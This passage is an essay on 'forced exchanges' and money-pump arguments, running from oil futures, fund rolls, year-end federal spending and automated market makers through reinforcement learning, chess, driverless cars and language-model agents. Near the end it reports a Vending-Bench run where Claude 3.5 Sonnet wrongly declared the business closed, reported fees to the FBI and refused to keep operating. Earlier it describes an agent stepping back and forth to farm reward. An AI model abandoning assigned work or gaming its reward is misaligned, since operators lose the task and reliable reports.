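Holders could still wait that afternoon, because the contract had one more day of trading. It settled at $10.01 the next day, so a trader who held on did $47,640 better per contract than one who sold at −$37.63. But nobody could count on a recovery, and after April 21 holders could no longer wait, because the exchange's rules required anyone with an open contract to go through with delivery or close it in a private deal.

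Traders who wanted to keep a stake in oil could "roll" by selling the May contract and buying the June one. The cost of rolling changed enormously over three trading days.

| Settlement | May price per barrel | Extra cost of June per barrel | Extra cost for one contract |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Friday, April 17 | $18.27 | $6.76 | $6,760 |
| Monday, April 20 | −$37.63 | $58.06 | $58,060 |
| Tuesday, April 21 | $10.01 | $1.56 | $1,560 |

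Part of the extra cost reflected the higher value of a June contract compared with a May one. But a trader who rolled at Monday's settlement paid $51,300 more for the same swap than one who rolled at Friday's.

Most traders had left in time. The number of open contracts fell from 634,727 on April 2 to 108,593 at the start of the April 20 session, and only 2,427 remained at expiry. Those who stayed had fewer people to trade with. During the two minutes that set the daily price, the exchange's list of outstanding orders for the May contract changed 47,554 times on April 13 but 1,157 times on April 20.

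Circular preferences had no part in this. Anyone who preferred more money to less and did not want 1,000 barrels of oil was in the same position. The deadline forced only one exchange. The expiry date was known in advance, and the futures exchange had been issuing notices about possible negative prices since April 3, so an agent that planned ahead could have closed its position earlier. Those who held on may have planned badly or been unlucky.

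Why the price fell so far is less clear. The CFTC staff say they do not identify a root cause. Berkovitz (2020), one of the regulator's commissioners, criticized them for this in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz*, calling the report "incomplete and inadequate". The cause matters for judging the market, but the contract's terms alone show that its holders faced a forced exchange.

### Funds that have to roll every month

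Some investment funds give their customers a stake in the price of oil by always holding a futures contract that is close to expiry. Such a fund has to sell each contract before it expires and buy a later one, so it faces a forced sequence of exchanges for as long as it exists.

Suppose the expiring contract sells for $20 a barrel and the next one for $21. The fund sells the first and buys the second. If the oil market doesn't change, the second contract will also be worth $20 when it is about to expire, and the fund will have lost $1 a barrel. If this happens every month for a year, the fund will have lost $12 a barrel while always holding the same kind of contract.

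Like the host with the wilting roses, the fund had no free way to keep what it had, which distinguishes its trades from the money pump they resemble. A fund with a perfectly consistent ranking of contracts would pay the same $12 if it wanted to hold oil for delivery next month. There is no obviously cheaper way to get the same thing, because tanks for storing real barrels also cost money, and contracts with later expiry dates may not follow the current price of oil as closely.

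When a fund publishes its roll dates, other traders know when it will have to sell one contract and buy another. They can make the same trades a few days earlier and then take the other side of the fund's. If this widens the gap between the two contracts from $1.00 to $1.10 a barrel, a fund with 10,000 contracts pays an extra $1 million. But traders who know the date may instead compete to deal with the fund, which would narrow the gap.

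Either way, these traders need to know only when the fund will roll, whereas the dean had to know the professor's preferences. So making the fund's preferences more consistent would not protect it, but rolling on unannounced dates might, if its rules allow that.

### Federal budgets that expire in September

US federal agencies must also commit most of their discretionary money by September 30, when the fiscal year ends, or return it to the Treasury. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) studied this deadline's effect on 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion.

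Agencies did 8.7% of this spending in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. An even spread would have put 1.9% in each week. Over a longer period, fiscal years 2003 to 2015, the Mercatus Center found that 16.3% of contract spending came in September, about twice an even share.

Some agencies appear to spend until the last minute. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that the office got a call at 9 p.m. every September 30, just after the fiscal year ended on the East Coast. The caller asked whether the office could use any money in its remaining three hours. Consistent with this account, spending in the Pacific time zone on contracts under $100,000 jumps by 75% on the last day of the fiscal year.

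Liebman and Mahoney explain the rush with a model in which the agency behaves quite sensibly. The year has two halves. Spending an amount *x* in one half is worth α · *v*(*x*) to the agency, where *v* rises more and more slowly as spending increases, and α measures how useful spending is in that half. The agency learns each α only when that half begins. With a budget *B*, it chooses its spending in the first half, *x*₁, to maximize

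α₁*v*(*x*₁) + E[α₂*v*(*x*₂)], where *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ *B*,

and E stands for the average over what might happen in the second half.

The agency therefore holds some money back early in the year in case of, say, an influenza outbreak. If no outbreak comes, it has money left over in September. It gains nothing by returning the money, so it spends all of it, even on things of little value. In the model, spending is wasteful if the last dollar does less good than it costs society to provide. If that cost is $1 and the last dollar buys 60 cents' worth of benefit, the agency gains 60 cents by spending it, but the public is 40 cents worse off.

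Liebman and Mahoney tested whether late spending is worse by examining 686 large information technology projects worth $130 billion. Each had a rating based on its cost, its timeliness and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) reports that, in the later, published version of the study, 25.79% of projects that began in the last week of the year received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3.04% of those from the rest of the year. The odds of a lower score were at least 2.3 times as high for last-week projects.

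The drop in quality among September projects became slightly larger when Liebman and Mahoney controlled for the projects' characteristics. This counts against the explanation that agencies leave certain kinds of project until September and that those kinds tend to go badly.

An agency can let September 30 pass without spending the rest of its budget, but it then loses that money. It could keep some of the value by buying next year's supplies early, but the law mostly prohibits this. The standard example of an improper purchase is a gasoline order placed three days before the year ends, for monthly delivery over the following year. The agency thus faces a forced exchange once a year. These exchanges do not form a chain as a fund's rolls do, because each September's money comes from a new budget rather than from what the agency bought the year before.

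The agency in the model has a single consistent goal, even though its behavior can look inconsistent. It might turn down a $1 million computer system in March and buy the same system at the same price in September. In March the money could still pay for an emergency, but by late September the agency must spend it or lose it. The waste arises because Congress takes back unspent money, so the agency gains nothing by saving it.

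If expiring budgets cause the waste, letting agencies keep unspent money should reduce it without any change in their preferences. The Justice Department provides a small test because it has special permission to carry over unused money for information technology. Its spending in that category does not surge at the end of the year, and the quality of its projects does not drop. Liebman and Mahoney warn that the finding on quality comes from one agency and a small number of contracts. Using their model, they estimate that if every agency could carry over money, and Congress could commit itself to not cutting the next year's budget in response, agencies could get the same value from 87 cents as they now get from a dollar. A three-month grace period would bring almost three-quarters of that benefit.

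### A program that cannot turn down a trade

An automated market maker is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger used for cryptocurrencies. It holds a pool of two assets and exchanges one for the other with anyone who asks. Liquidity providers supply the assets and share the fees that traders pay. The program executes any trade that fits its formula, without human review.

Under the best-known formula, the constant-product rule, a pool that holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars must keep *x* · *y* unchanged after every trade, apart from fees. For example, a pool with 100 tokens and $100 has a product of 10,000.

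1. Someone buys 10 tokens. The pool has 90 left and needs 10,000 / 90, or $111.11, so the buyer pays $11.11.
2. Someone buys another 10. The pool has 80 left and needs $125, so the buyer pays $13.89.

The price rises as tokens leave the pool. For very small trades it equals *y* / *x*, which is $1 at the start.

The program has no information about prices elsewhere. Suppose the pool is back at 100 tokens and $100 when the price on other exchanges jumps to $1.40. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, will buy tokens from the pool until its price is also $1.40. The pool then holds 84.52 tokens and $118.32. The arbitrageurs have paid $18.32 for 15.48 tokens that they can sell elsewhere for $21.68, a profit of $3.36.

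Suppose the outside price then falls back to $1. Arbitrageurs sell the 15.48 tokens, now worth $15.48 elsewhere, back to the pool for $18.32, making another $2.84. The pool again has 100 tokens and $100.

After both trades, the pool holds exactly what it started with, and arbitrageurs have made about $6.20 from it. The pool has lost nothing compared with refusing both trades, but it would have gained that $6.20 by making the same trades at outside prices. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022), the source of this scenario, compares the pool with a portfolio that makes identical trades at market prices and calls the shortfall loss-versus-rebalancing.

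The pool can also do worse than if it had refused to trade. If the outside price rises from $1.40 to $1.80 instead of falling back, the pool ends up worth $268.33, while its original 100 tokens and $100 would have been worth $280.

### The loss formula

Milionis and colleagues work out how fast these losses build up. Suppose the outside price rises by a small amount, from *P* to *P* + d*P*, and arbitrageurs buy a quantity d*x* from the pool. Its price rises steadily as they buy, so on average they pay about *P* + d*P*/2 for something worth *P* + d*P*. The pool loses

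d*x* · d*P* / 2.

The quantity they buy is proportional to the change in price, so the loss depends on the square of that change. Doubling the change roughly quadruples the loss, and a fall causes the same loss as an equal rise.

In a model where the price moves continuously, with volatility σ, the rate of loss is

ℓ = (σ²*P*² / 2) · |*x*′(*P*)|,

where *x*(*P*) is the number of tokens the pool holds when the price is *P*, and |*x*′(*P*)| is how quickly that number changes as the price moves. Under the constant-product rule, *x*(*P*) = *L*/√*P*, where *L* is the square root of the product. This makes ℓ equal to *L*σ²√*P* / 4. The pool as a whole is worth 2*L*√*P*, so the rate of loss as a share of its value is simply

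σ² / 8.

With volatility of 5% a day, a pool loses 0.05² / 8, or about 0.031%, of its value each day, which is $312.50 for a pool worth $1 million. The model omits several complications, including the fees that arbitrageurs pay, which make some of their trades unprofitable.

None of this loss comes from inconsistent preferences. Milionis and colleagues point out that a pool behaves like a textbook shopper who stays on one indifference curve, a line connecting combinations of goods that the shopper likes equally. For the pool, these are combinations whose quantities have the same product. One can therefore treat that product as the pool's utility, and no trade reduces it.

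So nobody can money-pump the program, because a series of trades that left it with the same number of tokens and fewer dollars would lower the product, which the rule doesn't allow. The program meets the consistency standard that the money-pump argument is meant to defend, yet it loses to arbitrageurs whenever the outside price moves. This supports Bales's point that consistent preferences don't protect an agent from someone who is better informed.

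The program has to fill every incoming order that fits the rule, so it may go through thousands of forced exchanges in a row. But the people who own the assets can withdraw their share at any time. They may choose to stay because the fees can exceed the losses.

### Whether the fees make up for it

Milionis and colleagues examined one large pool on Uniswap, the leading exchange of this kind, from August 2021 to July 2022. The pool traded ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for a digital dollar. Fees minus losses to arbitrageurs came to 8.16% a year, but the providers' overall return was −6.20% because they also owned ether while its price was falling.

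That pool used the constant-product rule in its original form, known as Uniswap v2. A later version, v3, lets providers concentrate their money in a narrow range of prices, where it earns more in fees but loses more to arbitrageurs. Fritsch and Canidio (2024), in *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity*, simulated positions in both versions over 2022 and 2023. In most of the largest v3 pools, fees were smaller than losses to arbitrageurs. In one of the most heavily traded, fees covered only about 80% of the losses. In the v2 pools, fees were about three times the losses during the second year.

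More recent data show a similar split. In *Not All LPs Are Equal* (2026), Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Uniswap Labs, studied trades from February to November 2025. They compared what a pool received in each trade, including fees, with what it gave up, valuing both at market prices 15 seconds later. All five v2 pools in their sample made money on this measure, although some estimates are too uncertain to rule out a loss. Of the 21 pools in v3 and the newer v4 that charged a 0.05% fee, 19 lost money. The v2 pools charge 0.3%, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

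Sadeghi and colleagues also separated providers who leave their money in a pool from those who add it and take it out within 20 seconds. Some of the latter add money just before a trade and withdraw it just afterward. In the largest v3 pool on Ethereum, the average loss was $1.15 for every $10,000 traded, compared with $1.51 for money left in the pool.

The fast-moving providers have something close to a right of refusal, because they can join the trades they like and skip the others. The 36-cent difference is a rough estimate of what the remaining providers lose by not doing this. It is rough because the method identifies providers by their blockchain addresses and misses anyone who splits their activity among several.

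### Automated traders that can refuse

Other automated traders can turn down a trade. When someone opens a web page, an advertising exchange may request bids from programs for the chance to show that person an ad. A program can decline by sending a no-bid response or letting the deadline pass. The opportunity is gone within a fraction of a second, but the advertiser still has its money. Bidding programs can therefore face thousands of deadlines a minute without being forced into an exchange. That could change if the advertiser's budget expires at the end of the month, because the program would then have to spend the money or lose it, like a federal agency near the end of its fiscal year.

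Trading firms that act as official market makers on stock and futures exchanges come closer to the pool's situation. They typically agree to keep offering both to buy and to sell in return for benefits such as lower fees. But a firm may have to quote for only part of the trading day, and it can often stop in exceptional circumstances, such as extreme volatility or a technical failure.

A market maker can change its prices even while the duty applies. If a token jumps to $1.40 elsewhere, the firm can cancel its offer to sell at $1 and post a new one at $1.41. It loses money only if an arbitrageur reaches the old offer first. The pool can't update its quote this way. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) notes that the pool's quote moves only when someone makes a transaction on the blockchain. In the example above, the arbitrageur makes that transaction.

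Speed helps limit the damage in both cases. Ethereum processes transactions in batches about 12 seconds apart, so a pool's price can be out of date for that long. Fritsch and Canidio estimate that batches every tenth of a second would reduce losses to arbitrageurs by 20% to 70%, depending on the assets. The pool would still have to accept every trade, but the outside price would have less time to move between batches.

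## Systems that must output an action at every step

Researchers who train AI agents by trial and error usually use a model in which the agent must choose an action at every step. Whether the agent must also make exchanges, like the pool that must accept every trade, depends on what the available actions do.

### The standard model of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take from numerical rewards. The usual description of the program's surroundings, called a Markov decision process, has four parts:

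- *S*, the set of states the world can be in;
- *A*, the set of actions the agent can take;
- *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*;
- *r*(*s*, *a*), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

At each step the agent observes the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to its next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

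Both *p* and *r* take an action as an input at every step, so without one the model has no next state and no reward. A designer who wants the agent to be able to wait must therefore include waiting among the actions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) does this with a "noop" action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

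An agent can stand still in state *s* if some action *a* is certain to leave the world in *s* without a negative reward, that is, if *p*(*s* | *s*, *a*) = 1 and *r*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0. A noop does not always meet this test, because a warehouse robot that does nothing stays where it is but a drone that switches off its rotors falls. Other actions can also meet the test. In many simple maze programs, an agent that walks into a wall stays in the same square.

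Waiting can lower an agent's score even if nothing around it changes. Designers often subtract a point for every step to encourage speed, so an agent that waits ten steps loses ten points. Giving less weight to later rewards has a milder effect. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, an agent that could collect 100 points immediately loses one point by waiting a step.

If the state includes a clock, the state changes at every step, whatever the agent does. The change matters only if the agent's rewards depend on the time. A robot that must deliver a box by noon loses reward by waiting at 11:59, but a robot with no deadline does not.

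### Why going in circles proves nothing

Suppose that a world has finitely many possible states and that every action changes the state. An agent in this world will keep returning to states it has already been in, whatever it prefers.

1. After *n* steps, the agent has been in *n* + 1 states, counting the one it started in. Only *n* different states exist, so it has been in at least one of them twice.
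2. No action leaves the state unchanged, so the agent must have left that state and come back.
3. Suppose also that the policy is fixed, so the agent always does the same thing in the same state, and that the world is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent then repeats what it did after its first visit, and goes around the same loop forever.

The first two steps apply even to an agent that chooses at random, and only the third needs a fixed policy and a deterministic world. The loop need not include the agent's starting state, since the agent may leave that state for good before it begins to repeat itself.

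For example, a security robot might have to move to a different room every minute, choosing among a lobby, a hall and a vault. Each move subtracts 1 point for battery use, and each visit to the vault adds 5 points. Starting in the lobby, the robot does best to go to the vault and then alternate between the hall and the vault, never returning to the lobby. Every two minutes it gains 5 points, loses 2 and ends up back in the same room, for an average gain of 1.5 points a minute.

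The robot has no better option than its current loop, though an observer who saw only the battery readings might think someone was pumping it, because it keeps using power to return to the same room. Going through all three rooms in turn would earn 5 points and use 3 every three minutes, a net average of about 0.67 points a minute, so the longer loop would be wasteful if points were its only goal. As in the earlier example of forced moves, the observer has to compare the robot's loop with the alternatives.

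Badly designed rewards can also make a consistent agent repeat the same moves indefinitely. Suppose a designer gives an agent 1 point for every step toward a door and nothing for steps away from it. The agent can keep earning points by stepping back and forth. The designer repeatedly awards points for no progress, while the agent gets what its rewards encourage.

### Chess has no pass

Chess players have to move on every turn. Every move changes the position, so each turn is a forced exchange and the game is a long sequence of them. This usually does no harm, because players can usually find a move that improves their position. They often also have a spare move that is almost like passing, such as shifting the king between two safe squares.

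A chess player who runs out of spare moves can end up in zugzwang, German for "compulsion to move", where every legal move makes their position worse and they would rather pass. Suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the other one. If it is White's turn, the white king has to step away from its pawn, and Black captures the pawn and goes on to win. If it is Black's turn, Black loses in the same way.

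Chess programs make use of the fact that such positions are rare. Suppose a program playing White has found a move that leaves it half a pawn ahead, and is now considering another. It could save time as follows:

1. It pretends that Black passes after the new move, so that White gets two moves in a row.
2. It searches the resulting position less deeply than usual, which is much faster.
3. If White comes out a pawn behind even with the extra move, the program rejects the new move without examining all of Black's replies. Black could presumably do at least as well by making a real move as by passing.

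Programmers call this the null-move heuristic. It fails in zugzwang, where all of Black's real moves are worse than the imaginary pass, so the program may reject a White move that wins. Programs often turn the heuristic off in endings with few pieces, where zugzwang is most common, or check the result with a second search in which Black has to move. They also don't use it when the side to move is in check, since passing would leave the king open to capture.

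The heuristic works well enough to be standard in chess programs, which is good evidence that being forced to move seldom hurts a chess player.

Players of Go take turns placing stones on a board, but they may pass instead. A pass leaves every stone where it is and lets the opponent play twice in a row, which is a serious disadvantage early in the game but does no harm once no useful moves remain. The game normally ends when both players pass in succession. Without the right to pass, players would eventually have to fill in territory they had already surrounded, and then the empty points that keep their own stones from being captured.

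Go also has a rule, called ko, that stops a player from immediately recapturing a single stone if this would restore the previous position. Without it, two players could capture and recapture forever. The rule prevents this loop by making the legal moves depend on the previous position as well as the current one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm to play both games in 2017. It produced an action on every turn in each game, and the game's rules, not the program, determined whether that action could be a pass.

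### When the world moves while the system computes

The standard model of reinforcement learning assumes that the world doesn't change while an agent chooses an action, just as a chess or Go position doesn't change while a player thinks. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) call this assumption unrealistic in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*. A large model may take a long time to choose an action, and nobody can pause the world outside a simulator while it does so.

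The model's added fifth part is a default behavior, such as staying still or repeating the last action, that takes over whenever the agent has no action ready. An agent that is still computing therefore does something whether or not it has decided to, and its designers or the physics of its situation determine what that is.

Riemer and colleagues measure the cost with regret, which is the reward an agent misses compared with the best policy acting at every step. They prove that regret over a period of length τ splits into three parts:

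Δ_realtime(τ) = Δ_learn(τ) + Δ_inaction(τ) + Δ_delay(τ).

The first part comes from exploring and making mistakes while learning, which would happen even if the world paused while the agent computed. The second comes from following the default when a better action was available. The third comes from acting on old information, because the world has changed since the agent began to compute.

In the worst case, where the default is always a poor choice, the loss from inaction grows in proportion to

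(τ / τ_I) × (τ_I − τ_M) / τ_M,

where τ_M is the length of one step of the world and τ_I is the average time between the agent's actions. The first factor is the number of actions the agent takes, and the second is the number of steps it misses between one action and the next. Suppose a game runs at 60 frames a second and a model needs half a second to choose each action. In one minute the model acts 120 times and misses 29 frames each time, so the default governs 3,480 of the 3,600 frames, or about 97%.

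Even if more training gave the model the best possible policy, the model could still leave 97% of the frames to the default action. But this doesn't hurt performance if the default is the best action.

Riemer and colleagues propose running many copies of the model at once, with staggered starting times. In this example, 30 copies that each take half a second could supply an action for every frame. The number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to the time each one takes. Staggering the copies eliminates the loss from inaction, but every action is still based on what the game looked like half a second earlier.

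How much the delay matters depends on how predictable the world is. The formula for this loss contains the term

1 − *p*^*k*,

where *k* is the number of steps that pass while the model computes, and *p* is the chance of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. In a fully predictable world *p* is 1, and the term is zero. If *p* is 0.99 and *k* is 30, it is about 0.26.

Riemer and colleagues tested their method on simulated Game Boy and Atari games, with doing nothing as the default action. *Pokémon Blue* lets the player set the pace, so a slow agent can eventually win its battles. Staggered copies of a 100-million-parameter model made faster progress in that game than a single copy that alternated between acting and learning. In *Tetris*, a piece keeps falling while the agent does nothing. Models with a million parameters or more that acted one step at a time did no better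 than random play, while staggered copies did much better even at around a billion parameters.

A noop therefore mostly delays the agent in *Pokémon Blue*, while in *Tetris* the agent loses the chance to put the piece somewhere better, and enough missed chances end the game.

The effect of delay varied between Atari games. In *Boxing*, where the opponent is unpredictable, staggered agents had trouble keeping up with human players as models grew. In *Krull*, which is more predictable, they could outperform humans despite a significant delay. These results depend on having a separate processor core for every copy. A robot with one small computer would have to act less often or use a smaller model.

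### Language models in games that do not wait

Language models that reason at length before acting face the same problem. For *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that advance at a fixed rate whether or not the model has finished reasoning. They measured time in tokens, the small chunks of text a model produces, so that the results would not depend on hardware speed.

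The default action varied by game. In *Freeway*, where the agent crosses a busy road, and *Snake*, where it steers a growing snake toward apples, the default was to keep moving in the same direction, so a snake can run into a wall while its controller is still computing its next move. In *Overcooked*, a cooking game with a partner, the default was to stay idle.

An agent that planned carefully before acting scored an average of 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens between steps, and 0.05 when it had 4,000. In one case it planned a good route from a position the snake had already left, then crashed when it followed that route.

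An agent limited to short computations always acted in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Wen and colleagues did better by combining careful planning with prompt action. One model planned continuously while another read the first model's unfinished reasoning and chose an action before each deadline. This system's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under the same increase in time pressure that had sharply reduced the score of the agent that only planned carefully.

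In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn when to stop thinking. They trained a small language model on *Snake* and *Frogger* and recorded a null action whenever the game advanced before the model had answered. A model trained only on paused versions of the games lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest time pressure.

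Three changes to the training helped:

| Training method | Score in *Snake* with 50 tokens per step |
|---|---:|
| Games that pause for the model | 0.02 |
| Games that do not pause | 0.55 |
| The model also sees new positions while it reasons | 0.60 |
| Time pressure also increases gradually during training | 0.85 |

These scores are for tasks the model had practiced. On a *Snake* task it had not practiced, the full method scored 0.60, compared with 0.01 for training in paused games.

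The experiment supports the earlier point that training can correct only the losses that occur during it. If the game pauses while a model thinks, thinking longer doesn't reduce its reward, so training doesn't teach it to be quick. Once delay reduces reward, the model learns to avoid some of the delay.

Like the market losses, these results do not require circular preferences, since the model that crashes the snake may have only one consistent goal, which is to get apples. The experiments are strong evidence that AI agents can face forced exchanges, but they do not show agents trading in a cycle and ending up worse off.

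### The car on a winding road

Research on side effects shows how badly things can go when designers treat a null action as harmless. The aim of this research is to stop an agent from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room, without listing every possible kind of damage in advance. Krakovna and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward at each step. The agent receives

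*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁),

where *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state that results from its action, *s*′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures how far the first departs from the second, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The agent's starting state fails as a baseline if the world changes by itself. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer and moves one square after every action, whatever the agent does. An agent penalized for departures from the starting state may take the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

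An agent avoids this problem by comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline, combined with a suitable measure of lost options, performed well in their simple environments.

But they also describe a case where it would fail. An agent is driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the penalty compares the car containing spilled coffee with a wrecked car, and the spill makes nothing worse than the wreck would have. The agent therefore receives no penalty for the spill, or for anything else the crash would have ruined.

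The driver on the winding road faces a forced exchange because holding the wheel still is as much a choice of direction as turning it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but point out that this is hard to define without knowing the agent's task. In *Measuring side effects*, Krakovna (2019) listed the problem among the field's open questions, along with how to define inaction outside toy environments.

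*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) holds that a default course of action can have bad outcomes, but that the agent does not cause them, so they are not side effects. This convention is reasonable for an agent that nobody has switched on yet, but much less plausible for one that is already driving a car, because its earlier actions put the car in motion. The paper leaves the choice of default to others and notes that doing nothing is hard to define in environments without a no-op action.

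### What counts as a safe stop

Designers of driverless cars have to choose what the car does by default on real roads. A car traveling at 60 miles an hour covers 88 feet every second and would keep moving if its software were switched off, so it needs a procedure for stopping.

Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a widely used standard for describing automated driving, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3 of the standard's scale, a person must be ready to take over and bring the car to this condition if necessary. At levels 4 and 5, the car must be able to reach it without help.

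The standard does not specify where the car has to stop. The car may pull off the road, return to its depot or stop in its current path. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry on a European reference site, gives examples of how much the choice depends on the situation. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and slow down gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately. The two simplest maneuvers in ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* are a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

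An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this definition is too lenient. If a minimal risk condition is whatever a car can manage in the circumstances, then a car that can only stop in its lane always succeeds by doing so. The essay distinguishes the best condition the car can reach from the one a working driving system should reach.

The best a car can do is sometimes worse than what an intact driving system could do. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may do the best it can by stopping in its lane, but the driving system has still failed, because an intact one would have reached the shoulder. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, there is no such difference, because no driving system could get the car to the shoulder. The distinction is useful for any agent with a null action, since doing nothing may be the agent's best available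 option only because of a defect in the agent.

Regulators have had to address the same question. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. A proposal for the accompanying text, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, uses the term "mitigated risk condition", in which the car is expected to be fully stopped with the parking brake on. It could stop in places such as its lane, the shoulder or the nearest parking spot.

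A stop can meet this description and still be dangerous. SAE's *ADS* (2026) proposed in April to amend the draft's reporting rules, on the grounds that the text does not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place. The text also did not define an unsafe place.

### When stopping is right, and when it is not

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour.

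Cruise told regulators that its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and ordered the car to pull out of traffic. This would be sensible after many minor collisions, since a car stopped in a busy lane may cause another crash. Here the car had already stopped, and staying where it was would have been far better. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one.

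Standing still would have kept the Cruise car's situation from getting worse, but the car on the winding road has no action that would do this. A rule that every car must stop when in doubt would have prevented the dragging, though it would not be safe on every road. Requiring every car to keep its controls fixed would cause crashes on bends.

Stopping can also become harmful gradually. On July 4, 2026, driverless Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars ran out of charge while idling and blocked traffic for hours (see also Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*).

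An electric car's battery charge is a holding that decays while the car waits, because its computers and sensors use power even when it is stationary. At first, waiting makes little difference, because the car has plenty of charge left and can drive away when the traffic clears. When the battery is nearly empty, a few more minutes of waiting leave the car unable to move.

Once the battery is empty, the car can stay where it is without losing anything more, but it still holds up everyone behind it. The term "standing still" leaves out this delay to others because it concerns only what the agent itself holds. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes another incident, in which a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars that would not move at an intersection and finally called the police. The cars may have lost very little by waiting.

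Such cases may become more common as the cars reach new places. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Stopping is the natural default in those situations, and how much harm it does depends on where the car is and how long it stays there.

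## Whether language-model agents can do nothing, and whether they do

A driverless car's designers decide what it does when it has no good move. Similarly, programmers who build agents from language models decide what happens when the model's reply includes no request for an action.

### One cycle of an agent

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, programmers connect the model to tools, such as functions that send an email or place an order, and run it in a loop:

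1. The software sends the model its instructions, its recent history and a list of tools.
2. The model writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool.
3. The software carries out any request and adds the result to the history.
4. The loop starts again, unless the software treats the task as finished.

The second step is a forced action. As Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *u*ᵢ, and the chance that it picks *i* next is

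*P*(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and τ, the "temperature", sets how random the choice is. These chances add up to 1, so the model always picks something. But the vocabulary normally includes a marker that ends the reply, so the reply can be blank.

An agent may therefore have several null actions. It can write a reply without requesting a tool, refuse the task, use a tool that waits, or announce that it has finished. The effect depends on the software. In an ordinary chat, nothing more happens after a reply with no tool request until the user writes again. Software for an agent that runs unattended may instead prompt the model to continue immediately.

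Programmers can also remove these options. If they require the agent to call a tool in every cycle, it can do nothing only if one of its tools has no effect. If they block every token except "A" and "B", the model can't refuse or ask a question.

The option to do nothing matters for agents that run on a schedule. Suppose an assistant checks for urgent email every half hour. If its software accepts "nothing to do" as an answer, most checks can end without notifying the user. But if every check has to produce a notification, the user gets 48 a day, even if none of the email is urgent.

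### A vending machine that charges for waiting

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or once the agent has failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, counting unsold goods at wholesale price.

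The agent has a waiting tool, which skips to the next morning. Waiting is a forced exchange in this setting, because each day costs $2 whether or not the agent sells anything. The agent can also reply without requesting a tool, which uses up some of the 2,000 messages but apparently costs no money, because only tools move the simulated clock. The software then sends the prompt "Continue on your mission by using your tools."

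In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine with goods that had not arrived yet. It misread the rules and treated ten days without sales as the end of the business. It sent an email announcing that the business had closed. When it found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that there was no longer a business to operate, and its last message was blank.

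The email could not close the business, because none of the tools that Backlund and Petersson describe can do that. But the model seems to have managed to do nothing. In one of its late messages it counted $24 in fees and $476 remaining, which was also the lowest final net worth in any of Claude's five runs. This suggests that the fees stopped when it stopped using tools, although the software kept prompting it for hundreds of messages.

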